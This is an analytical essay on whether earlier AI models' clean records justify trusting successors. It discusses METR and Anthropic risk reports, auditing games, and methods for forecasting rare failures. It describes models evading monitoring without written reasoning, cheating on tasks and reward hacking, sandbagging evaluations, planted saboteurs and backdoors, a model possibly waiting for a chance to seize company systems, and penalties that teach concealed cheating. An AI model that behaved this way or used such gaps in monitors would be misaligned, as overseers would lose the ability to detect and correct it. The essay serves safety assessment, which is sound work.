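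METR had more serious doubts about whether Anthropic's tests would have caught a misaligned model, and some of these doubts apply to the earlier models too. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring competently when its written reasoning was switched off. If so, warning signs would have been less certain to appear. METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not used the same detection procedure for both. This difference suggests that two models can misbehave differently even when their developer considers them similar, although cheating on a programming task is very different from sabotage.

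METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. This evidence comes from the new model itself, so it doesn't depend on how closely that model resembles earlier ones. But it only became available after the release, so it could support a decision to keep Opus 4.6 on the market but not the decision to release it. A few weeks without incidents would also be weak evidence of safety if the model was prepared to wait months before misbehaving.

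The record also looked quieter than it was. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity incident with an early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, but that the company found the transcript only in August. The incident revealed no hidden goal, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but the delay shows that a serious event could stay out of the record for seven months.

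METR had already relied on experience with previous models in its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not reveal, but considered this unlikely given that experience and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

### From "very low" to "low"

The similarity premise weakened within two months. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Mythos Preview, which was significantly more capable than any earlier Claude model and worked more autonomously. The increase in capabilities from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases, so Anthropic gave the argument from earlier models less weight than before. It still considered the argument some evidence, because the aspects of development most relevant to alignment had changed less.

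Anthropic's reason for expecting warning signs had also changed. In February it relied mainly on how widely people had used the earlier models. In April it relied on those models' inability to hide coherent misaligned goals across so much use. The second reason is better, because a model that can conceal its aims from one user can perhaps conceal them from a million, but it applies poorly to later models. If Opus 4.6 was unable to hide bad aims, its clean record is good evidence about its own aims, but a more capable successor might have bad aims and hide them.

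Two other statements in the April update are hard to reconcile with the argument. Anthropic warns that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, so its assessment of one model doesn't automatically extend to similar later ones. It also describes Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released, yet rates the risk as higher than for any earlier model, though still very low, because the model was more capable. Risk could therefore grow even if each new model behaves better than the last.

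In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but the tasks were not hard enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do. An assessor needs that limit to know that a new model is not dramatically more capable than the old one. Anthropic (2026) still rated alignment risk as very low in the system card released with Mythos 5.

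Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, as they stood in mid-July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings that month from "very low" to "low", and cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. The system card for Fable 5.1 confirms the change, which Anthropic attributes to increased uncertainty after the disclosures. The company had learned that it understood its models' behaviour less completely than it had thought, but it had not discovered a model with dangerous goals.

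### The claim that models can't hide

In August Anthropic set out its reasoning more formally than before. It divides the risk it covers into three parts:

risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown context-dependent misalignment.

Pervasive misalignment affects behaviour across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment occurs only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss, as with the agent and its mirrored folders. The two unknown parts cover only severe misalignment. Each of the three parts is calculated by multiplying the probability that such misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The argument from earlier models is now one of four reasons to think that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

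Much of this depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*. These are abilities to deliberately undermine the company's oversight, for example by planning without leaving traces in the written reasoning or by disguising an action. The absence of warning signs is evidence of good aims if a model lacks these abilities, but we would expect a careful model that has them to show no warning signs even if its aims were bad.

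The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, by Anthropic's own admission, many of the other claims fail if the first is false. He thinks the first claim is probably true for now, though he is sceptical of the evidence, most of which comes from evaluations that a model with strong covert capabilities could sandbag. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour as reliably as it supposes, since it found the cybersecurity incidents only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

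A small calculation shows how the premises combine. Suppose that 5 percent of models from a given training process have coherent misaligned goals. If such a model can't hide, there is a 95 percent chance that someone sees warning signs. Let c be the probability that a misaligned model can hide its goals completely. The probability that it leaves a clean record is then

q = 1 − 0.95(1 − c),

and the probability that the old model was misaligned, given its clean record, is 0.05q / (0.05q + 0.95). Now let s be the probability that the new model resembles the old one in whatever determines its goals. If it doesn't, treat it as a fresh draw from the process, with the original 5 percent risk. The probability that the new model is misaligned is

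s × (probability that the old one was) + (1 − s) × 0.05.

| Chance that the new model resembles the old (s) | Misaligned models can't hide (c = 0) | One in ten can hide (c = 0.1) | Half can hide (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 3.8% |

The 5 and 95 percent figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. When both premises are strong, the old record cuts the risk from 5 percent to 0.3 percent. A 10 percent chance that the new model is different more than doubles that risk and accounts for about two-thirds of the new total. If half of all misaligned models could hide, the risk would be 2.7 percent even if the new model were almost certainly similar to the old one. More users of the old model would help only by raising the 95 percent figure, which is already high.

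METR's minor issue in March disputed s, and Anthropic itself lowered s when it gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview. The August report depends more on c. Mowshowitz's question about noticing concerns the 95 percent, and his doubt is hard to dismiss after an incident stayed hidden from January to August.

There is no agreed way to estimate s either, because two models can be close on one measure and far apart on another. By the figures Mowshowitz quotes, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, a lead he puts at about a month of ordinary progress. On a test of how well models substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scores 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scores 50.3 percent. The second measure seems more relevant to research sabotage.

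### Proven in use

Safety engineers have dealt with a similar argument for decades. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, a manufacturer may treat a component as *proven in use* if operating experience shows that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. The component must have a restricted and clearly specified function. The experience must come from a specific configuration, used under conditions that are the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. Where the conditions differ, the manufacturer must analyse the difference and test whether it matters. If someone later modifies the component, the standard's rules for modifications apply, and the old record is no longer enough by itself.

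An annex to the standard applies the same arithmetic as the rule of three to software. It assumes that past inputs had the same distribution as future ones, that runs were independent with regard to the cause of failure, and that somebody would have detected any failure. Each assumption has already caused problems in the case of the maintenance agent.

Critics disagree about whether the requirements for proven-in-use arguments are too strict or too loose. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) objected that most earlier treatments used elementary probability models, such as drawing balls from an urn, and therefore imposed very restrictive requirements. They proposed a more general mathematical model that would fit a wider range of products. Other critics object that the conditions are too easy to claim and too hard to verify. A manufacturer may know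 how many units it has sold but not how many hours they ran, and an operator who clears a fault by restarting a device may never report it. The term "sufficiently close" also leaves a lot to the judgement of someone with an interest in selling the product.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, shows how that judgement can go wrong. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance unit used software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that one routine converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit number. The value had never been too large on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed sooner after launch, so the value exceeded the limit and the unit shut down. The backup unit had failed a fraction of a second earlier because it ran the same software. Nobody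 had tested the unit on the new rocket's trajectory, and the routine served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff.

In that case the software was identical and only the conditions had changed. A new AI model has different weights and usually gets different work. It would fail almost every condition for a proven-in-use claim, starting with the requirement that its function be restricted, since people use a general-purpose model for whatever they like. Opus 4.5's record could at best count as operating experience of Opus 4.5, and Anthropic doesn't claim more than that. It uses the record to set a prior for the next model and then adds tests of that model. That is a reasonable use of a record that can't certify the successor, but it leaves open what the prior should be.

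### Replacing a system with a better one

Suppose an assessor is sure that a new system is at least as reliable as the one it replaces. If she reuses her probability distribution for the old system's reliability, her predictions will be optimistic once the new system has also passed some tests. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) showed this in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced…*, using conservative Bayesian inference to work out what an assessor may believe about a replacement.

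In the maintenance agent example, suppose the assessor thinks the old agent's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 episodes, and she is certain that the new agent is no worse. She assumes the new agent has one of the same two rates, then tests it on 10,000 episodes and sees no failures. An agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes would almost never pass that test, so she concludes that the new agent's rate is about one in 100,000.

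But it is equally consistent with her beliefs that the new agent is ten times better than the old one in the bad case, failing once in 10,000 episodes instead of once in 1,000. Such an agent has a 37 percent chance of passing the test, compared with 90 percent for the good agent. After the clean record she should still give the higher rate a probability of 29 percent, and her expected failure rate should be 3.6 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. The new agent is better in this scenario, yet the assessor should end up less confident, because the improvement has made the remaining failures too rare for the test to find reliably.

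Developers usually train a new model against the failures they found in the old one. If the training makes a dangerous behaviour rarer without removing it, the new model will do better on the same tests, but passing them will be weaker evidence that it is safe. Anyone who carries over a prior from the old model therefore has to ask whether the new model would fail as visibly as the old one did.

The example also assumes the assessor is certain that the new model is no worse than the old one, and no AI developer has that certainty. An engineer who fixes a known fault in an otherwise unchanged program may have good reason to think the program is no worse, though even such a fix can go wrong. Retraining a model changes its behaviour everywhere at once. The developer may be 90 percent confident that the new model is no worse, but in the other 10 percent of cases the old record puts no limit on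 how bad it could be, and the assessor has to rely entirely on tests of the new model.

The gap can be wide even between releases a few months apart. In November, METR (2026) judged from its own tests and information from Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked automatically.

### When serious harm comes within reach

Even a new model with the same goals as the old one may have opportunities that the old one never had. A model that would seize control of a company's computers if it had a real chance of success has no reason to try while it's bound to fail. Its flaw stays dormant during that time, so its good behaviour in millions of conversations is no evidence of good aims.

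Eliezer Yudkowsky states the objection starkly in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argues that developers can't train a system by letting it attempt lethal acts and correcting it afterwards. They must train it under safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. If it doesn't, they may not get another attempt. On this view, all experience with weaker models comes from safe conditions, so it doesn't test whether good behaviour will carry over.

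Mowshowitz raises a related objection to the August report, in which Anthropic treats misalignment that appears only in narrow contexts as less worrying than the pervasive kind. He points out that the context could be one where the model is confident it isn't being tested, or has the leverage to gain a lot by misbehaving. He thinks such misalignment might be even more dangerous than the pervasive kind, and no earlier record would show it.

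Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but he expects them to learn a lot beforehand from experiments and from failures in weaker systems. Anthropic gives a similar reply to the worry about waiting models, which is that it expects intermediate failures to come first.

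Which of them is right depends largely on whether models misjudge their chances, and whether they do so independently. Suppose that a misaligned model wrongly thinks it has an opening once in a million conversations. In 100 million conversations it would make about 100 premature attempts. Even if people notice only one attempt in 20, the chance that they miss all 100 is 0.6 percent, so gradual deployment would work very well. But if the model waits for something that has not yet come up in any conversation, such as permission to change its own access controls, it will never misjudge its chances, and the expected number of premature attempts is zero.

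There is some evidence that a gradual rollout can reveal problems before a model reaches the public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview passed a 24-hour alignment review before its wider use as an agent within Anthropic, and that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that control should rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation than on tests before release.

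The record mostly contains cases of a model pushing past obstacles to finish its task. These cases help predict recklessness, which Anthropic also found in later incidents. They are much weaker evidence about a model that pursues its own aims and waits for a good opportunity, because nobody has yet caught one doing so in ordinary use. That may be because no such models exist, or because those that exist are still waiting.

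The stakes also rise with capability, which makes the record harder to interpret. Companies give each new model more autonomy because it is more capable and because its predecessor behaved well. By April, Anthropic could no longer rely on limited access alone to rule out any of the kinds of sabotage it was considering. Good behaviour at one level of access is some evidence about behaviour at the next if the two levels are close together. If a company grants a lot of new access at once, the earlier record provides much less evidence, however long it is.

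### Shared causes behind the premises

The first premise is that many people used the earlier models, but each model is only one trial of what Anthropic's training tends to produce, however many people use it. The list in Anthropic's February report has 17 entries older than Opus 4.6. If each were an independent trial of the training process and none was coherently misaligned, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of the next model being coherently misaligned would be 16 percent. Most of the 17 were also too weak to pursue a hidden goal for long, so fewer of them are relevant trials. If only three were relevant, the bound would be 63 percent.

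Warning signs may also fail to appear for a shared reason. Anthropic had an AI supervisor check at least 10 percent of the code edits and commands that Claude made for most employees. The supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week. A second Claude model filtered out common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. The supervisor had caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks in a trial, but nobody had tested the filter that way. By February the supervisor was Opus 4.5 itself, so the model whose good behaviour mattered most to the argument may have supplied part of the evidence for it. METR warned that a signal that triggered misbehaviour in one copy of a model might also trigger it in the model's monitors.

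Opus 4.5's record supports three parts of Anthropic's case. It is evidence that Opus 4.6 has good aims and that tests before release predict behaviour afterwards. Because Anthropic used Opus 4.5 and earlier models to run and score its automated audits, the record is also some evidence that the scoring was honest, though the company says it relied mainly on dozens of hours of human review for that assurance. If Opus 4.5 had been hiding something, all three parts would fail together. An assessor who multiplies their probabilities of failure as if they were independent will be far too confident.

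The similarity premise depends on shared causes, since Opus 4.5's record is evidence about Opus 4.6 only if the same data, methods and people shaped both. But those shared causes can pass on flaws as easily as virtues, including flaws that no record has yet exposed. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of experiments by Owain Evans describes one way this could happen. Researchers taught a model to prefer owls and had it generate apparently meaningless sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, and the effect was strongest when the two had the same base model. Anthropic acknowledges a similar effect in its own work, where training future models on an earlier model's output often transfers that model's tendencies.

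If successive models are very alike, a clean record for one is good evidence about the next in familiar conditions, but the whole series is little more than one trial of whether the training leaves a dormant flaw. If the models differ a lot, they are closer to independent trials of the training process, but each one's record is weaker evidence about its successor. A developer therefore can't treat the series both as many independent trials and as one system's long record.

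Some shared causes also grow stronger from one model to the next. According to figures Cheema discusses, awareness of being tested has influenced the choices of successive Claude models in a growing share of audits. Cleaner audits with each new model therefore don't necessarily mean that the models are better aligned.

Outside review can break some of these links if the reviewers have their own evidence. In March, METR ran its own tests and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. For the August case, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find bad inferences in it, but they can't find incidents the company missed.

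## Ways to make a record more informative

A chemist who finds no arsenic in a sample can check the result by running the same test on a sample that does contain arsenic, called a *positive control*. AI developers can likewise put a model with a known flaw through their safety tests. The company with the maintenance agent could train a copy to delete mirrored folders, then give it the same 10,000 jobs. The copy would also finish with a clean record, because the company's servers have no mirrored folders. The company would then learn that the original agent's clean record is no evidence against that flaw. A second copy, trained to delete ordinary files occasionally, would test whether the log records deletions.

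Controls with planted flaws can test only for flaws that someone has thought to plant, but they can show how strong the evidence from a clean result is, which the number of trials alone can't show.

### Discrimination between flawed and sound models

Let q₁ be the probability that a test procedure catches a flawed model, and q₀ the probability that it raises an alarm about a sound one. Kaur measures the procedure's *discrimination* by

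κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|.

Each bit of evidence from a clean result halves the odds that the model is flawed. The skilled attack campaign described earlier succeeds against 90 percent of flawed models and 10 percent of sound ones, so one clean run yields log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If it succeeded against 85 percent of sound models instead, a clean run would yield under 0.6 bits. Five clean runs would yield 2.92 bits, still less than one clean run of the original campaign.

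Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models with a known dangerous capability but almost never report how often their tests catch these models. The false-alarm rate q₀ is harder to estimate because it requires testing acceptable models, and nobody can be sure which models are acceptable. A cautious calculation needs only an upper limit on q₀, which gives a lower limit on κ.

Bits from separate runs add up only if the runs are independent. Kaur asks testers to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. If this makes the runs independent, three clean runs of the better procedure would cut the odds of a flaw by a factor of 9³, or 729. But suppose the outcome depends only on the model, so that the procedure always catches the same 90% of flawed models and always raises a false alarm on the same 10% of sound ones. The two rates are unchanged, but every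 later run repeats the first result, so three clean runs would cut the odds by a factor of only nine, the same as one run. A new operator who uses the same methods may not help much.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

Estimates of q₁ for hidden flaws come mostly from auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting its training rewards. Sandbagging was harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors could not identify the sandbagging models from behaviour alone. The researchers warn that ten models and one team of auditors can't give a detection rate, and that the team can't play again once it knows the answers.

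Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions to check for false alarms. An automated auditor probed the models, and a researcher, given two hours, then classified all five correctly. The auditor's summaries and average scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, including statements of intent, but these got lost among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed minor misbehaviour.

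The audit caught all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms on the other two models, which is encouraging but weak evidence. By the exact 95 percent bounds, the catch rate could be as low as 37 percent and the false-alarm rate as high as 78 percent, so the audit might still be unable to tell the two kinds of model apart. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide.

AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to confess. An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best additional tool, which uses a second model to write many pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. On the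 hardest models to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent.

Every target had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't measure false alarms. If there were none, a clean result from an audit that catches 58.0 percent of flaws would yield 1.25 bits, and one from an audit that catches 22.2 percent would yield 0.36. If those rates applied to the maintenance agent, a clean result from the first audit would lower the probability of a dormant flaw from 5.3 to 2.3 percent, and one from the second would lower it to 4.2 percent. Both reductions are modest, but a million clean episodes on the company's own servers had not lowered the probability at all.

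Repeating the same audit would probably add less than the formula implies, because the misses cluster on particular behaviours. Two auditors with different methods should therefore catch more than one auditor working twice as long. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The auditor rarely found it through conversation, but a tool that has the target write the user's side of a conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. When the auditor was given transcripts from a separate automated audit, its successes with models that defer too much to users rose from 17 of 64 attempts to 41. Its successes with models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 attempts to 37, because it relied on the transcripts and explored less.

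Training can improve an auditor, but it can also raise q₀. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that under their first reward schemes an auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. To keep false alarms low, they had to include models with no planted behaviour among those it trained on.

The planted flaws may also all be easier to find than a real one, because researchers created them by narrow fine-tuning. This tends to leave recognisable traces inside a model, while a flaw that grows out of ordinary training may be more diffuse. The average success rate on AuditBench's models varied with the planting method, from 51.3 percent for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2 percent for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which combination produces flaws closer to those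 of future models.

### Forecasts from near-failures

A tester can also learn more from each trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it harmfully on another try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of them.

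Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. For each test prompt they estimate the *elicitation probability*, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores, plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line at the top end of the scores.

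Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the tenth riskiest has a p of one in a million and the riskiest has a p of one in 1,000. The base-ten logarithm of p then halves, from −6 to −3, between the top 1 percent of prompts and the top 0.1 percent. If both points lie on the line, every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the logarithm again for the riskiest prompt. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would have a p of 10^−1.5, or 3 percent, and the riskiest of 100,000 would have a p of 10^−0.75, or 18 percent. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would very likely have shown no failures.

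Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. Over all the test sizes they tried, it was that close 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. They forecast for sets of prompts up to 1,000 times the size of the test. For most of these experiments they tracked the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer would have taken too many samples.

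Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. They altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm, since every estimate would miss any kind of harm that the judge can't recognise.

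They also report good forecasts for unseen prompts, but that test was easier than it sounds. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and split the 7,725 prompts at random into a test set and a deployment set, so nearly every request had versions in both. A new wording can still change p a lot. For the model Phi-4, one request had a p of about one in a million, but the worst of its 25 rewordings had a p of 19 percent.

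Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and say they didn't study what happens otherwise. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method can fail even when this assumption holds. Schwarzer and Niekum scored real user prompts marked as toxic by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tried. In theory, this happens whenever later use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. They built such a case from attempts to extract a password, of which 0.32 percent were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, but the 891 later prompts usually contained at least one. The fitted line then describes the common prompts well but doesn't account for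 the rare ones. A near-failure can reveal a weakness before it causes harm, but only if the tests include the condition that triggers it.

Another way to get realistic conditions is to replay real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They kept each conversation up to a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. For kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. In the simulation, the new models suspected they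 were being tested about as rarely as in real use. Overall, however, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including the tools the model could use, and much less to changes in what users asked. A fault in the simulated environment affects every conversation that depends on it, so replaying more conversations would reduce the random error in the forecast but not the error caused by the fault.

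### Counting kinds of incident

When a record contains incidents, a developer can often fix each kind or plan for its return, and may worry more about kinds nobody has seen. In 1953, I. J. Good published an estimate of the probability of these unseen kinds, now called the Good–Turing estimate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it as the share of observations whose kind occurs exactly once in the sample.

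We can estimate the chance that the next episode will show a new kind of incident by removing one episode from the record and treating it as the next one. It shows a new kind only if that kind occurs nowhere else in the record. If 12 kinds were each seen exactly once in 100,000 episodes, this is true of 12 of the 100,000 episodes we could remove, so the chance is about 12 in 100,000. Kinds seen twice or more don't add to this estimate, and neither do uneventful episodes, which together count as one very common kind.

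An estimate can be well off, though. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n, or a typical error of about 250 in 100,000 for a record of 100,000 episodes. A record with only a few unusual incidents is far from that worst case, but a developer deciding whether to stop testing would still prefer an upper bound. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides one that stays valid however often the developer checks it. An ordinary bound holds only for a test of fixed length, so a developer who checks it every day and stops on the first good result is more likely to stop when the bound is too low by chance. The paper's basic method assumes that the test tasks are independent draws from real use and that somebody recognises every failure. The paper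 also extends the method to cases where the test tasks differ from real ones in a known way, and to cases where a fallible AI judge does part of the checking.

For a clean record, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, whether the record has ten episodes or ten million. The bound from Li and colleagues avoids this defect but can't improve on the rule of three. If nobody has seen a failure, any failure would be of a new kind, so the probability of a new kind of failure is the same as the failure rate.

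Clustering can also make the estimate too low. Suppose each flaw in the maintenance agent causes a burst of five wrongful deletions at one customer. Then no kind of incident occurs exactly once, so the estimate is zero even if every new customer brings a new kind of incident. Counting customers instead of jobs would correct this, but no count can correct for a move to a new setting, where incidents that were impossible before may be common.

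The method is more useful for a clean record if it counts conditions instead of incidents. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing reasoning in this way, and also counts conditions that a system has encountered too few times to be reliable in them. Suppose 300 of the agent's 10,000 jobs each used a server set-up that appears only once in the record. If the mix of customers stays the same, about 3 percent of future jobs will use a set-up the agent has never encountered. The company can therefore estimate how often the agent will face new set-ups, though not how it will behave on them.

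### Evidence about causes

Two agents that behave identically in every condition tested may still work differently inside. In ordinary software, engineers can often see the difference by reading the program. Anyone who traced the routine that failed on Ariane 5 could have found the 16-bit limit and worked out before launch which rockets would exceed it.

*Root-cause analysis* applies the same approach to an incident or near-failure. Investigators identify the mechanism that produced it, then ask where else that mechanism operates. Suppose the agent once asks permission to delete a harmless duplicate, and investigators find that it recognises duplicates only by comparing contents. Before it encounters any mirrored folders, they can predict that it will delete them. Now suppose the program that carries out the agent's commands refuses to delete any folder on a list of mirrors. Once investigators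 have verified that program, they can rule out such deletions on any server with a correct list, whatever the agent's model does. The company still needs separate evidence that the list is correct.

This works best when the mechanism is in ordinary code. When the cause is in a model's weights, as with the biased reasoning in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, investigators can usually identify contributing factors but not prove they have found them all.

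*Interpretability* research tries to work out what a model's internal activity means. In principle it could find a dormant flaw without its trigger, but results so far are mixed. In AuditBench, interpretability tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, but slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly not to confess. Some individual results were better. The auditor found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks the model's activity into recognisable features. However, two tools that only prompt the model reached 15.

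Interpretability methods look better when researchers know the answer in advance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, several methods showed promise only after the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, and the researchers caution that this isn't strong evidence the methods would have worked blind. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Altering the models' activity along a direction derived from six general questions worked no better than using random directions. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but someone worried about an unknown backdoor wouldn't have the trigger.

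*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) instead retrains a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled experiments this made hidden behaviours appear even though the testers didn't know the triggers and the examples didn't closely match the behaviours. An assessor worried about a dormant flaw would want such a method, but nobody has yet compared it with other kinds of audit. Until someone measures how often such a tool catches planted flaws of several kinds, its failure to find anything is weak evidence that a model has none.

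### What a report of a clean result should disclose

Developers already have much of the information that readers need to weigh a clean result, but they seldom publish it. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials for a harm rate. None of the documents described how the trials depended on one another. Kaur proposes a template for developers to complete for each model and each category of harm. The next table shows how the company might report the most important items, with invented results for the controls.

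| Item | Report for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | One maintenance job. 10,000 jobs, with no wrongful deletions in the log |
| Clusters | 20 templates, with 500 jobs from each |
| Intracluster correlation (ρ) | 0.1, estimated from an earlier model's mistakes. The 95 percent upper bound is 0.41 percent, or 0.03 percent if the jobs were independent |
| Conditions covered | The company's own servers, with standard names and recent backups. No mirrored folders |
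| Detection rate on controls | The log recorded 47 of 50 planted deletions. A copy trained to delete mirrored folders passed every job |
| Changes since the record began | Same model throughout. New logging software after job 6,000, and the controls tested only the new version |

Each row lets a reader correct a different error. Kaur recommends publishing both the ordinary bound and one that allows for clustering. If the developer can't estimate ρ, an upper limit will do. The developer should also give the false-alarm rate on sound models, because the detection rate alone doesn't determine κ. Before running the test, the developer should choose the smallest difference it must detect.

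A developer with several kinds of evidence needs to report them separately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. If the same AI judge scores all three, the developer should disclose this, because one blind spot in the judge could make all three miss the same failures.

Kaur's template has no entry for changes over time, but a record that spans several months needs one, especially for fixes. Suppose a monitor catches an agent cheating on its tasks, and the developer retrains the agent with a penalty for each case the monitor detects. If the monitor then finds nothing, the agent may have stopped cheating or may have learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that the penalty can restore honest work on tasks the system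 is confident it can solve. On other tasks, it leads to concealed cheating whenever concealment lowers the system's net reward by less than the penalty would and concealed cheating earns a higher net reward than honest work. Removing the reward for cheating, or rewarding the system for admitting that a task can't be solved, doesn't always lead to concealed cheating.

A developer who reports a clean record after a fix should say what the fix penalised or rewarded, restart the count of trials from the date of the fix, and check the result with a monitor that was not used in the training. Hochberg also proposes that developers report incidents, fixes and the results of these checks to an independent body, because outsiders otherwise lack the evidence to judge whether a fix has worked.
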